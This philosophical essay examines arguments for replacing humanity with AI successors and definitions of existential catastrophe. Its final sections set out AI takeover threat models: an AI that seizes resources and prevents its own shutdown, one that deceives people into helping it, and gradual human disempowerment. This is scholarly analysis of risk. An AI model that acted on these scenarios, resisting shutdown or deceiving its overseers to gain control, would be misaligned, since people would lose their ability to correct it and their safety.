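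Shiller's moral argument starts with climate change. It would be wrong to keep polluting for our own gain if this greatly harmed future generations. Yet our choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffered would not have existed if we had chosen differently. We therefore can't explain the wrong by saying we made those people worse off. Shiller concludes that we must have a duty not to choose a future with much lower wellbeing. He then argues that it is hard to justify this duty without also accepting a reason to choose much higher wellbeing when it requires little sacrifice from us. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

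Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. In a footnote, he says that a stronger thesis, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same reason, is about as plausible.

The step from avoiding harm to providing benefits is weaker than Shiller suggests. The victims of climate change would suffer, whereas the humans who lived on instead of the machines might have good lives. We can object to creating avoidable hardship without thinking that good lives should be replaced whenever better ones are possible. Shiller replies that almost every large policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so we could hardly permit any of them unless the benefits counted for something. That seems right,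 but the benefits could count enough to justify building a railway without justifying the end of our species.

The assumption about vices is also much more controversial than it looks. In the paperclip case, engineers create something very capable but fail to give it the character they wanted. People who worry about misaligned AI think this sort of failure is likely, so they would reject the assumption before reaching the moral argument.

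Shiller argues against improving ourselves instead, because it will probably be easier to design new creatures from scratch than to repair bodies that were never designed for repair, and because even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more diverse than we are. But he allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. If those communities could sustain themselves, Homo sapiens would not be extinct, and his argument would support a much smaller human population rather than none.

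The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, so it matters how the last generations would feel. Shiller thinks they need not despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. Danaher gives this some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that creating such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. But this is only a reason to create such beings, and we could get the same benefit without dying out.

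More recently, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella has promoted the idea of a "worthy successor". Torres reports that Faggella held a symposium on it in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, which by Faggella's account drew AI founders and researchers from all the top Western labs. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to control the government and determine the future path of life. This is a far higher standard than any of the tests above, and the paperclip AI would fail it. But the standard concerns who should be in charge, so a person could think that a machine should govern us and still want humans to go on living under it.

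### Objections to replacement

Nobody has asked the roughly eight billion people alive today whether they want successors. Shiller takes this concern seriously and says his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on anyone or involve anyone's suicide. He adds that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children. He envisions generational replacement, or a population that gradually dies out.

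These limits make the proposal much more humane, but they may also make it impossible to carry out. Torres's highest figure for a minimum viable human population was 40,000, or about one in every 200,000 people alive today. If just that many people declined to be replaced and raised their children to do the same, the species could survive indefinitely. So a replacement that respected everyone's wishes would probably not end in extinction.

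The exception would be a case in which everyone changed their mind. Torres imagines a superintelligence, exceptionally good at social manipulation, that convinces the whole world that having children is wrong, so that our species dies out over 120 years. If it used good arguments and no coercion, Torres thinks that people who consider extinction bad only because of the process of dying out would have no objection. Torres roughly shares that view, so Torres's opposition to replacement must rest mainly on how it would happen, or on Torres's sympathy for "humanism". However, it would be very hard to tell good arguments from skilful manipulation if the speaker were far more intelligent than we are.

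People could also drift into replacement without ever deciding on it. *Émile Torres*, a contributor page at The Nation, summarises a July 2026 article about a "merge" with AI. According to the summary, many of us are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. If each step seems minor and convenient, people may never be asked to consent to the overall change.

A different objection appeals to attachment to our own kind. Shiller thinks this attachment is understandable but is a bias, like those in favour of our own sex or race. The comparison is only partly fair. Racial bias is wrong largely because it leads people to treat others worse than they deserve. If we decline to create artificial creatures, there are none for us to treat badly. If conscious machines did exist, the comparison would be much stronger, and we couldn't justify harming them just because they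 weren't human.

Opponents of replacement could also appeal to Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* argues against such views. If he is right, opponents will have to rely on consent, attachment and doubts about the machines, since better artificial lives would otherwise seem to count in favour of replacement.

The harshest criticism of replacement is that it is a form of eugenics. Torres takes the phrase "digital eugenics" from Tegmark and applies it to a 2024 paper by Lavazza and Vilaça on artificial descendants. In the later article, Torres uses it for plans to eliminate biology altogether, either by uploading our minds or by building separate AIs to take over. Torres argues that these plans are more radical than twentieth-century eugenics because they would replace the whole species, rather than make some groups of humans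 dominant over others.

The comparison with eugenics has some merit. Shiller explicitly models part of his argument on the principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life, and he judges human lives in general to be "quite suboptimal". But much of what made historical eugenics so terrible was coercion, including forced sterilisation and killing, and Shiller rules out force. The comparison fits better where a few companies or founders would make the choice for everyone else, whatever they thought of the lives they were replacing.

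Torres says that the idea of replacing humans with autonomous AIs has become wildly popular in Silicon Valley over the past decade. The evidence in the article consists mostly of statements by prominent individuals, Faggella's account of his own event, and a remark by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier that he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people. This shows that the view has supporters, some of them influential, but not how common it is among the people who build AI systems.

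## Existential catastrophe: the loss of most of the future's value

Whether humanity's replacement would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good the future would be afterwards. People who welcome the replacement and people who dread it disagree about this, though they can agree that Homo sapiens would be gone. Most definitions of existential catastrophe cover extinction and outcomes that are about as bad but leave people alive. They differ over how to measure the loss of value and whether an event that will probably cause such a loss already counts.

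### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, harm short of extinction must be permanent to count. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as "endurable", however horrible it was, because humanity could recover. A world government that used surveillance to stay in power forever might well be existential.

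In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded this to say that an existential risk threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its "potential for desirable future development". He divided such risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

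| Class | What happens | Varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None listed |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can put right | Unconsummated realization (it never uses its technology well), ephemeral realization (a good start that is bound to decay) |
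| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | None listed |

Bostrom therefore judges whether extinction is premature by a civilisation's level of technology rather than by the date. If a mature civilisation achieved a good part of what it could and then died out because the universe ran out of usable energy, he would call that an existential success.

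Only the first class requires humanity to die out early, and "humanity" here means intelligent life from Earth. If machines without consciousness replaced us and built a rich civilisation, Torres would call this a normative extinction. Bostrom gives almost the same case as an example of unconsummated realization, along with futures full of minds far less happy than they could have been.

Bostrom also changed his mind about whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, a choice by humanity to die out should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including any that would be fairly benign under some theories of value. He added that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

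In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord distinguishes three types of existential catastrophe by what humanity gets locked into: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In a dystopia, civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value.

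Ord's dystopias need not be miserable or imposed by force. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, collects his examples of a "desired dystopia", including a world that never recognises some serious injustice and so continues it forever, and one in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable they are. Ord compares locking in the present state of the world to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

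### Why extinction is too narrow

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers possible definitions, starting with the simplest, on which an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. She objects that this definition lacks the qualifier "premature", so it would count even an extinction that came as late as physics allowed. She also objects that it gives too much importance to the species. Greaves thinks human extinction would be an especially large loss because of our intelligence and unusually high capacity for wellbeing. If a successor had both, our disappearance need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

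In a footnote, she allows that even a takeover by a non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe, because the AI might create large numbers of other beings with very good lives after humans had died out. On her account, the future's value depends on many beings with high welfare existing throughout the long future, whether or not the AI is one of them.

Her repaired definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" is better than "on Earth", because nothing terrible has happened if our descendants leave an uninhabitable planet and do well elsewhere. Under this wording, an unrelated alien civilisation also can't make up for our extinction. Adding "sentient", which Bostrom's definition lacks, changes how we classify the unfeeling machines. For Bostrom, humanity survives as those machines but squanders its future, whereas on the repaired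 definition the relevant kind of life has gone extinct.

The footnote about the non-sentient AI is slightly awkward for this definition. If the AI waited a thousand years before creating anyone, intelligent and sentient life from Earth would have ended and then restarted, and it's unclear whether that counts as extinction. This isn't a problem for someone who only considers how much welfare the future contains, because a thousand-year gap hardly affects the total.

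A more serious problem is that the definition omits every catastrophe that people survive. Greaves gives three examples:

- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who live afterwards have very poor lives.
- Extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

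These examples differ greatly in their politics and physical circumstances, but in each the future contains far fewer people, much worse lives, or both. If the Earth could have supported ten billion people at a time and now supports only a hundred million, the future contains 99% fewer lives even though humanity lasts just as long. Society at any given time might look fairly ordinary. The loss consists mostly of people who will never exist, and moral theories disagree about how much their absence matters and therefore about how large the loss is.

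### Counting the value actually lost

To include these cases, Greaves takes premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Greaves assumes this for the sake of argument, and says that people who disagree would need a different benchmark.

One way to apply the benchmark is to count an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes "the loss of a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". Greaves measures the value of that future by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This includes the effects of our survival on other animals, but excludes the pleasures of aliens we never meet, since they would have those anyway. Because the measure uses only differences in value, it doesn't require deciding which outcomes have a value of exactly zero. Temperature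 in Celsius is similar. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, but one rise in temperature can still be twice as large as another.

This definition applies in hindsight (*ex post*). Nobody can be certain that a takeover is an existential catastrophe until they know how long it lasts. People can still try to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe without knowing exactly which events would turn out to be one.

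More strangely, this definition means that almost anything might turn out to be an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help someone across the road. The delay slightly changes whom they meet and when they have children, and a century later one of their descendants founds a permanent dictatorship. Helping them caused the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe.

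We might say that you only caused the catastrophe, because nothing in the road-crossing itself was bad. This distinction works for a disaster like the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, where we naturally count the deaths as part of the event. But most of the loss from a permanent dictatorship, or even from extinction, is spread over the whole future that would have followed. If we counted only the harm within the event, the standard examples of existential catastrophe would not qualify.

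Greaves doesn't think that the road-crossing verdict is clearly wrong. The verdict gives us no reason to stop helping people across roads, because refusing to help is just as likely to produce a dictator. But anyone who wants to avoid the verdict could require the event's effects to be reasonably predictable, which would bring the definition close to one based on expectations.

### Expected value and a worked example

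The proposal to use expectations comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Two hypothetical dictatorships motivate this definition. In the first, nobody can escape, and the regime lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage was done when the regime took over. Bostrom's definition handles this case better because it counts the takeover, which permanently destroyed humanity's potential. In the second, humanity has a slight chance of escaping, and Bostrom's wording doesn't settle whether the takeover counts. Leaving it out would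 be wrong, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as any other existential catastrophe. But if we include it and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

Some numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a regime takes over the world and looks permanent, but there is a 10% chance that it will end. The future is worth 100 if it ends and 5 if it doesn't, on a scale where immediate, painless extinction is worth 0. The future was also worth 100 before the takeover. Its expected value is now:

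0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

The takeover has therefore removed 85.5% of the expected value, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord can call it an existential catastrophe on the day it happens. People who count only the value actually lost can say that day only that it probably is one. If the regime never falls, the takeover reduced the future's value by 95 and was an existential catastrophe from the start. If the regime does fall, the future is still worth 100 and there was no existential catastrophe.

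The verdict also depends on what counts as "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. The takeover meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one, which would require the chance of escape to be below about 5.3%. Ord deliberately leaves his threshold vague, though he requires that very little of our potential remain. Greaves thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept is vague. That seems right for discussion, but the vagueness matters more if people use the category to make decisions. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. With a threshold of 50%, the rule doesn't distinguish between losing 49% of the future's value and losing none.

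If the regime in the example then destroys the last resistance, expected value falls from 14.5 to 5, a loss of about two-thirds of what was left. This loss exceeds the 50% threshold, so it counts as a second existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that there can be two in a row. If the regime falls instead, expected value rises from 14.5 to 100. They call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They give the origin of life as a probable example.

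Preventing a catastrophe and promoting a eucatastrophe are often the same activity. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 5, so its expected value is 52.5. Either outcome would change the expected value by 47.5, or about 90%, and making the good outcome more likely makes the bad one less likely. But if the good outcome is 95% likely, reaching it adds only about 5% to the expected value, while missing it removes almost 95%. Greaves points out that in such a case a catastrophe is possible but a eucatastrophe is not.

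### Whose probabilities?

Defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value requires choosing a set of probabilities. If we use the probabilities people actually believe, a bad day that makes someone gloomy about the future could count as an existential catastrophe by their probabilities. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim, whether or not the person has worked out how strongly it does.

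But we can't simply check whether those probabilities change after the event. If everyone dies, nobody is left whose evidence could change. Greaves instead takes the probabilities from before the event and asks what they would be on the supposition that it happens. In the version that uses ordinary conditional probability, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

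Here E(V) is the expected value of how things go, E(V | C) is the expected value given C, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. For the takeover, the left side is 100 − 14.5 and the right side is α × 100.

A case that Greaves calls Secret Lock-in is a problem for this formula. A dictatorship rules the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it, but powerful AI has already made its rule permanent and only the inner circle knows. Suppose that, on the public's evidence, an overthrow has a 50% chance of success, so the expected value is 52.5 on the scale above. If people then discover conclusive evidence that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 5. The discovery removes about 90% of it, so the formula classes the discovery as an existential catastrophe. But the discovery doesn't change the regime, and the real catastrophe was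 the takeover.

Readers had already raised this problem in a forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. One commenter said that learning that a comet was about to hit the Earth would itself count as a catastrophe. Another added that we could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. Someone replied in the report's defence that it specifies objective probabilities to avoid this problem.

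Greaves's solution is counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what would be true if the event happened, rather than what we should believe if we learned of it. We change only what the event would cause. Finding a document about the lock-in wouldn't cause a lock-in, so the worlds where the regime can be overthrown keep their 50% probability, even though some of them now contain misleading documents. Expected value stays at 52.5, and the discovery is only bad news. Decision theorists use the same operation to separate acts that cause good results from acts that are merely evidence of them.

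Imaging still has difficulty with catastrophes that we already know have happened. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it. Supposing that it began in 2010 then changes nothing, so it doesn't seem to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging it by the evidence available just before it began. She notes that theories of scientific evidence have a similar problem with facts scientists already know, and she expects the same solution to work for both.

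Objective chances avoid this problem, because we can compare the chances before and after 2010. But they can't be the chances of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, what actually happens always had a probability of 1, and no event could change the expected value of the future. They would have to be higher-level chances, like a coin's 50% chance of landing heads, or the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which John F. Kennedy put at between one in three and even. But chemistry, psychology and political science could all give different chances, and it is hard to say which are the right ones. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities for this reason, but doesn't claim to have refuted the use of objective chances.

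### What "potential" could mean

Bostrom and Ord both use the word "potential" instead of "expected value". Greaves argues that "potential" should mean expected value, and she rejects two other interpretations.

Defining humanity's potential as the best future that is still possible fails because very little ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. The definition also fails in less fanciful cases. In the worked example, the best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so by this definition the regime has not reduced humanity's potential at all. Greaves makes the same point with a dictatorship that has only a 1% chance of falling.

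We could also define potential as how well we would expect things to go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are worrying because we don't expect humanity to act well. If everyone acted as well as possible, nobody would set up or maintain a global dictatorship.

Greaves's objection is strongest while the dictators can still step down, because they are part of humanity too. It also applies before a takeover has happened. But if the dictators have built a system of control that no human can switch off, even the best course of action would leave people trapped, so humanity's potential would have fallen on this reading.

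She concludes that we should weigh the possible futures by their probabilities, and that it is then less confusing to talk about expected value directly. Ord would lose some flexibility by agreeing, because he deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

### Permanence and purely descriptive definitions

None of the formulas above requires the loss to last. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there were enough of them, this would reduce expected value as much as premature extinction would.

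Greaves would exclude the case by requiring the loss to be permanent. Her preferred definition is "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The requirement is meant to focus attention on the catastrophes that people actually worry about, which reduce welfare across the whole of the future. Excluding the sadist's crime doesn't imply that it would be any less bad, and someone who gave great weight to suffering might want to keep it in the category.

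Adding "permanent" could also bring back the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition. If people overthrow the regime in the worked example, the loss wasn't permanent. One way to avoid this is to judge permanence by the probabilities at the time of the takeover. On that day, people should expect much lower welfare in every later century, even though they have a 10% chance of overthrowing the regime.

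Requiring permanence moves the definition slightly towards describing existential catastrophes rather than evaluating them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Scientists often avoid explicit value judgments, so a descriptive term might make it easier for them to discuss the subject. Such a definition would also work differently when people disagree about values.

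Greaves is unconvinced, because scientists could study particular events, such as a lock-in involving AI, without deciding whether they count as existential catastrophes. A descriptive definition also wouldn't remove disagreements about value. Suppose two people are considering a future in which technology stops improving. If "existential catastrophe" means a failure to reach technological maturity, both can agree that this future is one, but they may disagree about whether it is bad. If it means a huge loss of value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but may disagree about whether this future is one. Greaves doesn't think either kind of disagreement is clearly easier to discuss.

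Bostrom said that the first two classes in his classification, human extinction and permanent stagnation, need only descriptive criteria, whereas identifying a flawed realization or a subsequent ruination requires a value judgment. We can apply the first two classes without judging value, but values influenced his choice of technological maturity as the test. He chose it because mature technology could support vast numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

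### Objections to the concept and its name

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, detail the objection that using the term requires a theory of value. They argue that the leading definitions express the outlook of a small group who combine transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism. Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's scheme counts this as permanent stagnation, one of four classes he considers comparably serious. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to put such a future in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

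Ord tries to avoid choosing a theory of value. He recommends that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then spend a long time working out together what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell which threats to remove until we know what they threaten. For example, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger to humanity's potential, while someone else may see faster progress as the danger.

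They concede that almost nobody would want some futures, such as a nuclear winter. Bostrom says something similar about a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technology it doesn't use. He compares "existential risk" to "democracy", a term whose borderline cases we can't classify without a value judgment, though we don't need one to see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy. This seems a good answer for extinction and permanent misery, but not for the billion years of modest, equitable life, because whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends entirely on the value judgment.

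Two more examples show how much the verdicts can vary. In *Endgame Philosophy*, *Calamity Theory* argues that genocide fits Bostrom's wording because its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human, although Bostrom had classed genocide as a terminal risk of local scope. In the forum discussion, a critic said that for Christians, conclusive proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. The reply was that "value" in the report is deliberately subjective, and that what counts as a catastrophe ought to depend on one's moral framework.

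Greaves similarly doesn't object to a definition that mentions value, since the reason for discussing these events is how bad they would be. She also notes that people who don't think extinction is very bad can still use the concept, since they probably regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe of the relevant size. The term is therefore useful to people with different values, but they may apply it to different events, so a speaker who wants others to understand which outcomes are included still has to list them.

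Cremer and Kemp would rather divide the subject, with some researchers studying what makes extinction good or bad and which forms of society are worth having, and others studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophes without settling those questions. As a first step, they suggest identifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

The name is a separate problem, because "existential" is an odd word for outcomes in which everybody goes on existing. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint, but says it supports renaming the concept rather than leaving it undefined. She also suggests that the word might fit because the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. This reply is rather weak, since we could equally call the closure of a good restaurant existential because it ends the existence of a good restaurant. She keeps the word for continuity with earlier work.

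Even "catastrophe" can mislead, because it suggests something sudden and noticeable. Convergence Analysis points out that an existential catastrophe might be slow, or might never look like a disaster to the people living through it. On Ord's view, a society that gave up all further technological progress by general agreement could be an example, and its members might celebrate the decision. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, since everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

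## How the three categories overlap in AI scenarios

Under the definitions Torres gave in Salon (2023), every final extinction is also a terminal extinction, but the reverse isn't true, because machines might carry on after the last human died.

Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* discusses a survey whose author, in a comment on the post, used "terminal extinction" more narrowly, only for cases in which humans disappear forever and leave no successors. In that usage, terminal and final extinction are the same thing.

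An existential catastrophe doesn't have to involve either kind of extinction, since a dictatorship could permanently ruin the future while billions of people remained alive. Whether either kind of extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on further assumptions. If Homo sapiens dies out and leaves no successor, calling this an existential catastrophe assumes that humanity could otherwise have lasted much longer and, on most definitions, that the extra time would have been good overall. Bostrom's 2013 wording doesn't need the second assumption, because it counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe.

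If we know only that an extinction is terminal, we can call it an existential catastrophe only by assuming that no successor would preserve most of the future's value. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) classify biological extinction as existential on the explicit assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification.

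### Six possible combinations

A scenario may or may not involve a terminal extinction, a final extinction or an existential catastrophe, which gives eight combinations. Two of these are impossible because every final extinction is also a terminal one. The table below, which is original to this report, gives a scenario for each of the other six.

Each row describes the world at a particular date. Without a date, the answer to the first question would always be yes, because no species can outlast the physical conditions for life. An (s) marks an answer that depends on what counts as a successor, and a (v) marks one that depends on a theory of value.

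| Scenario | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and then breaks down | Yes | Yes | Yes (v) |
| The last humans die when the universe can no longer support life | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unconscious AI replaces us | Yes | No (s) | Yes (v) |
| Flourishing conscious successors outlast us | Yes | No (s) | No (v) |
| Humans survive under permanent AI or totalitarian control | No | No | Yes (v) |
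| Humans survive and flourish | No | No | No (v) |

If a successor must be conscious, an unconscious AI does not count as one, so the extinction is final and the scenario is classified the same way in all three categories as the one in which the AI breaks down. If a successor must share our genes, the extinction is final even if a machine civilisation flourishes afterwards. Many people would not consider that extinction an existential catastrophe, even though it happened long before the universe became uninhabitable.

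The test for successors could also require that they preserve most of the future's value. Any replacement that was an existential catastrophe would then also be a final extinction. The table would no longer have a row for the unconscious AI, and people would have to agree about value before they could say whether an extinction was final.

In nearly every row, the answer about existential catastrophe depends on what one values. Someone who values Homo sapiens for its own sake might call our replacement by flourishing machines a catastrophe. A pessimist who thinks the future would have contained mostly suffering might deny that even the murder of everyone was a catastrophe. A transhumanist might think that humans who flourished for a billion years without improving their biology had wasted most of their potential. The exception is the death of the last humans at the end of the universe. If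 things went well until then, their deaths take away almost nothing, whatever one values.

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, some speakers argue that AI-led missions could put human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, which would preserve something of humanity if people on Earth died out. This hope lies somewhere between survival and succession. The capsule would hardly be a successor by itself, but if a machine later grew people from the DNA, the extinction would not be terminal, as with the DNA in the automated freezers.

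### A sudden takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual account of AI catastrophe the decisive hypothesis. On this account, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The account usually relies on the claims that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that very different goals give an AI reasons to do similar things, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching it off. Kasirzadeh uses an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

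She then describes the conditions such an AI would need to succeed. Finance, energy, manufacturing and communications would have to be connected closely enough for it to extend its control from one to the next. Nothing could limit its growth the way running out of prey shrinks a population of predators. An AI that acquires more computing power becomes better at acquiring still more.

This mechanism could lead to several of the outcomes in the table. An AI whose goal required all the Earth's matter would kill everyone, whereas one that only needed to stay switched on might keep people alive under guard. Kasirzadeh defines the risk in terms of "humanity" rather than Bostrom's wider wording, mainly because most discussion of AI risk concerns humans. She therefore doesn't settle whether the AI itself could count as a successor.

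Some researchers doubt that a takeover would end in extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (also carried by Common Dreams, 2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues that killing everyone would be very difficult. He lists four things the AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive without people to maintain it. It would need the last because some people would probably survive the first attack, and it would have to keep working until it had killed them. If it broke down before then, humanity would not go extinct, and the survivors might recover.

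The first requirement seems too strict. In Minsky's example, the AI does not aim to cause extinction, and people die because it uses the resources they need to live.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. We tend to overlook this dependence because we have never lived without it. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter more.

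AI could remove this dependence by doing nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to firms that let AI decide. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to their citizens, as happens in some states that live off oil revenue. All of this could happen without anyone intending it, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

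If the state responded by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only shift the burden from the economy to politics, where AI would already be making citizens less necessary.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, but they can no longer direct the economy, and almost all of its activity serves AI operations. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive.

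Kulveit and colleagues claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is easy to accept in the absolute case. In the relative case, whether the claim holds depends on what people could have achieved if they had kept control. If ten billion people live comfortably but without power, someone who cares only about welfare will call this a catastrophe only if a future under human direction would have been far better. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of control enormous even if nobody's quality of life falls.

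Kulveit and colleagues also claim that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. The argument for this is less complete. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of the economic scenario, in which AI takes over people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic survival needs. But people who can't afford food might still grow it, and a few scattered farming communities would be enough to prevent extinction. For humans to go extinct, AI systems would also have to take or ruin their land. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that pollution, resource depletion or war could cause human extinction once automated industries could sustain themselves without people.

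If that happened, the extinction would be terminal, but the automated economy would remain. Kulveit and colleagues mention Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after it has lost all consciousness. This scenario would belong in the table row in which an unconscious AI replaces us.

### Accumulated harms and collapse

Kasirzadeh's alternative to the decisive hypothesis is the accumulative hypothesis, which is also gradual but ends in a sudden collapse. Over many years, smaller AI-related harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock that it could once have absorbed.

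Her main example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have made it hard to know what to believe, and attackers can reach critical infrastructure through insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and people who no longer trust each other or their governments can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

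Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why nobody could recover from it. The survivors would still have farmland, books and many useful skills. If they rebuilt within two centuries, the collapse would have been a terrible disaster but probably not an existential catastrophe. If they never could, the three answers in the table would be the same as for permanent AI control, even though there might be no working AI left.

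Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats people as too passive. He says the feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, whereas people have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers have gone on strike over the use of AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and will probably adopt AI differently.

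The complaint about feedback is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but expect that AI could help states predict and suppress it.

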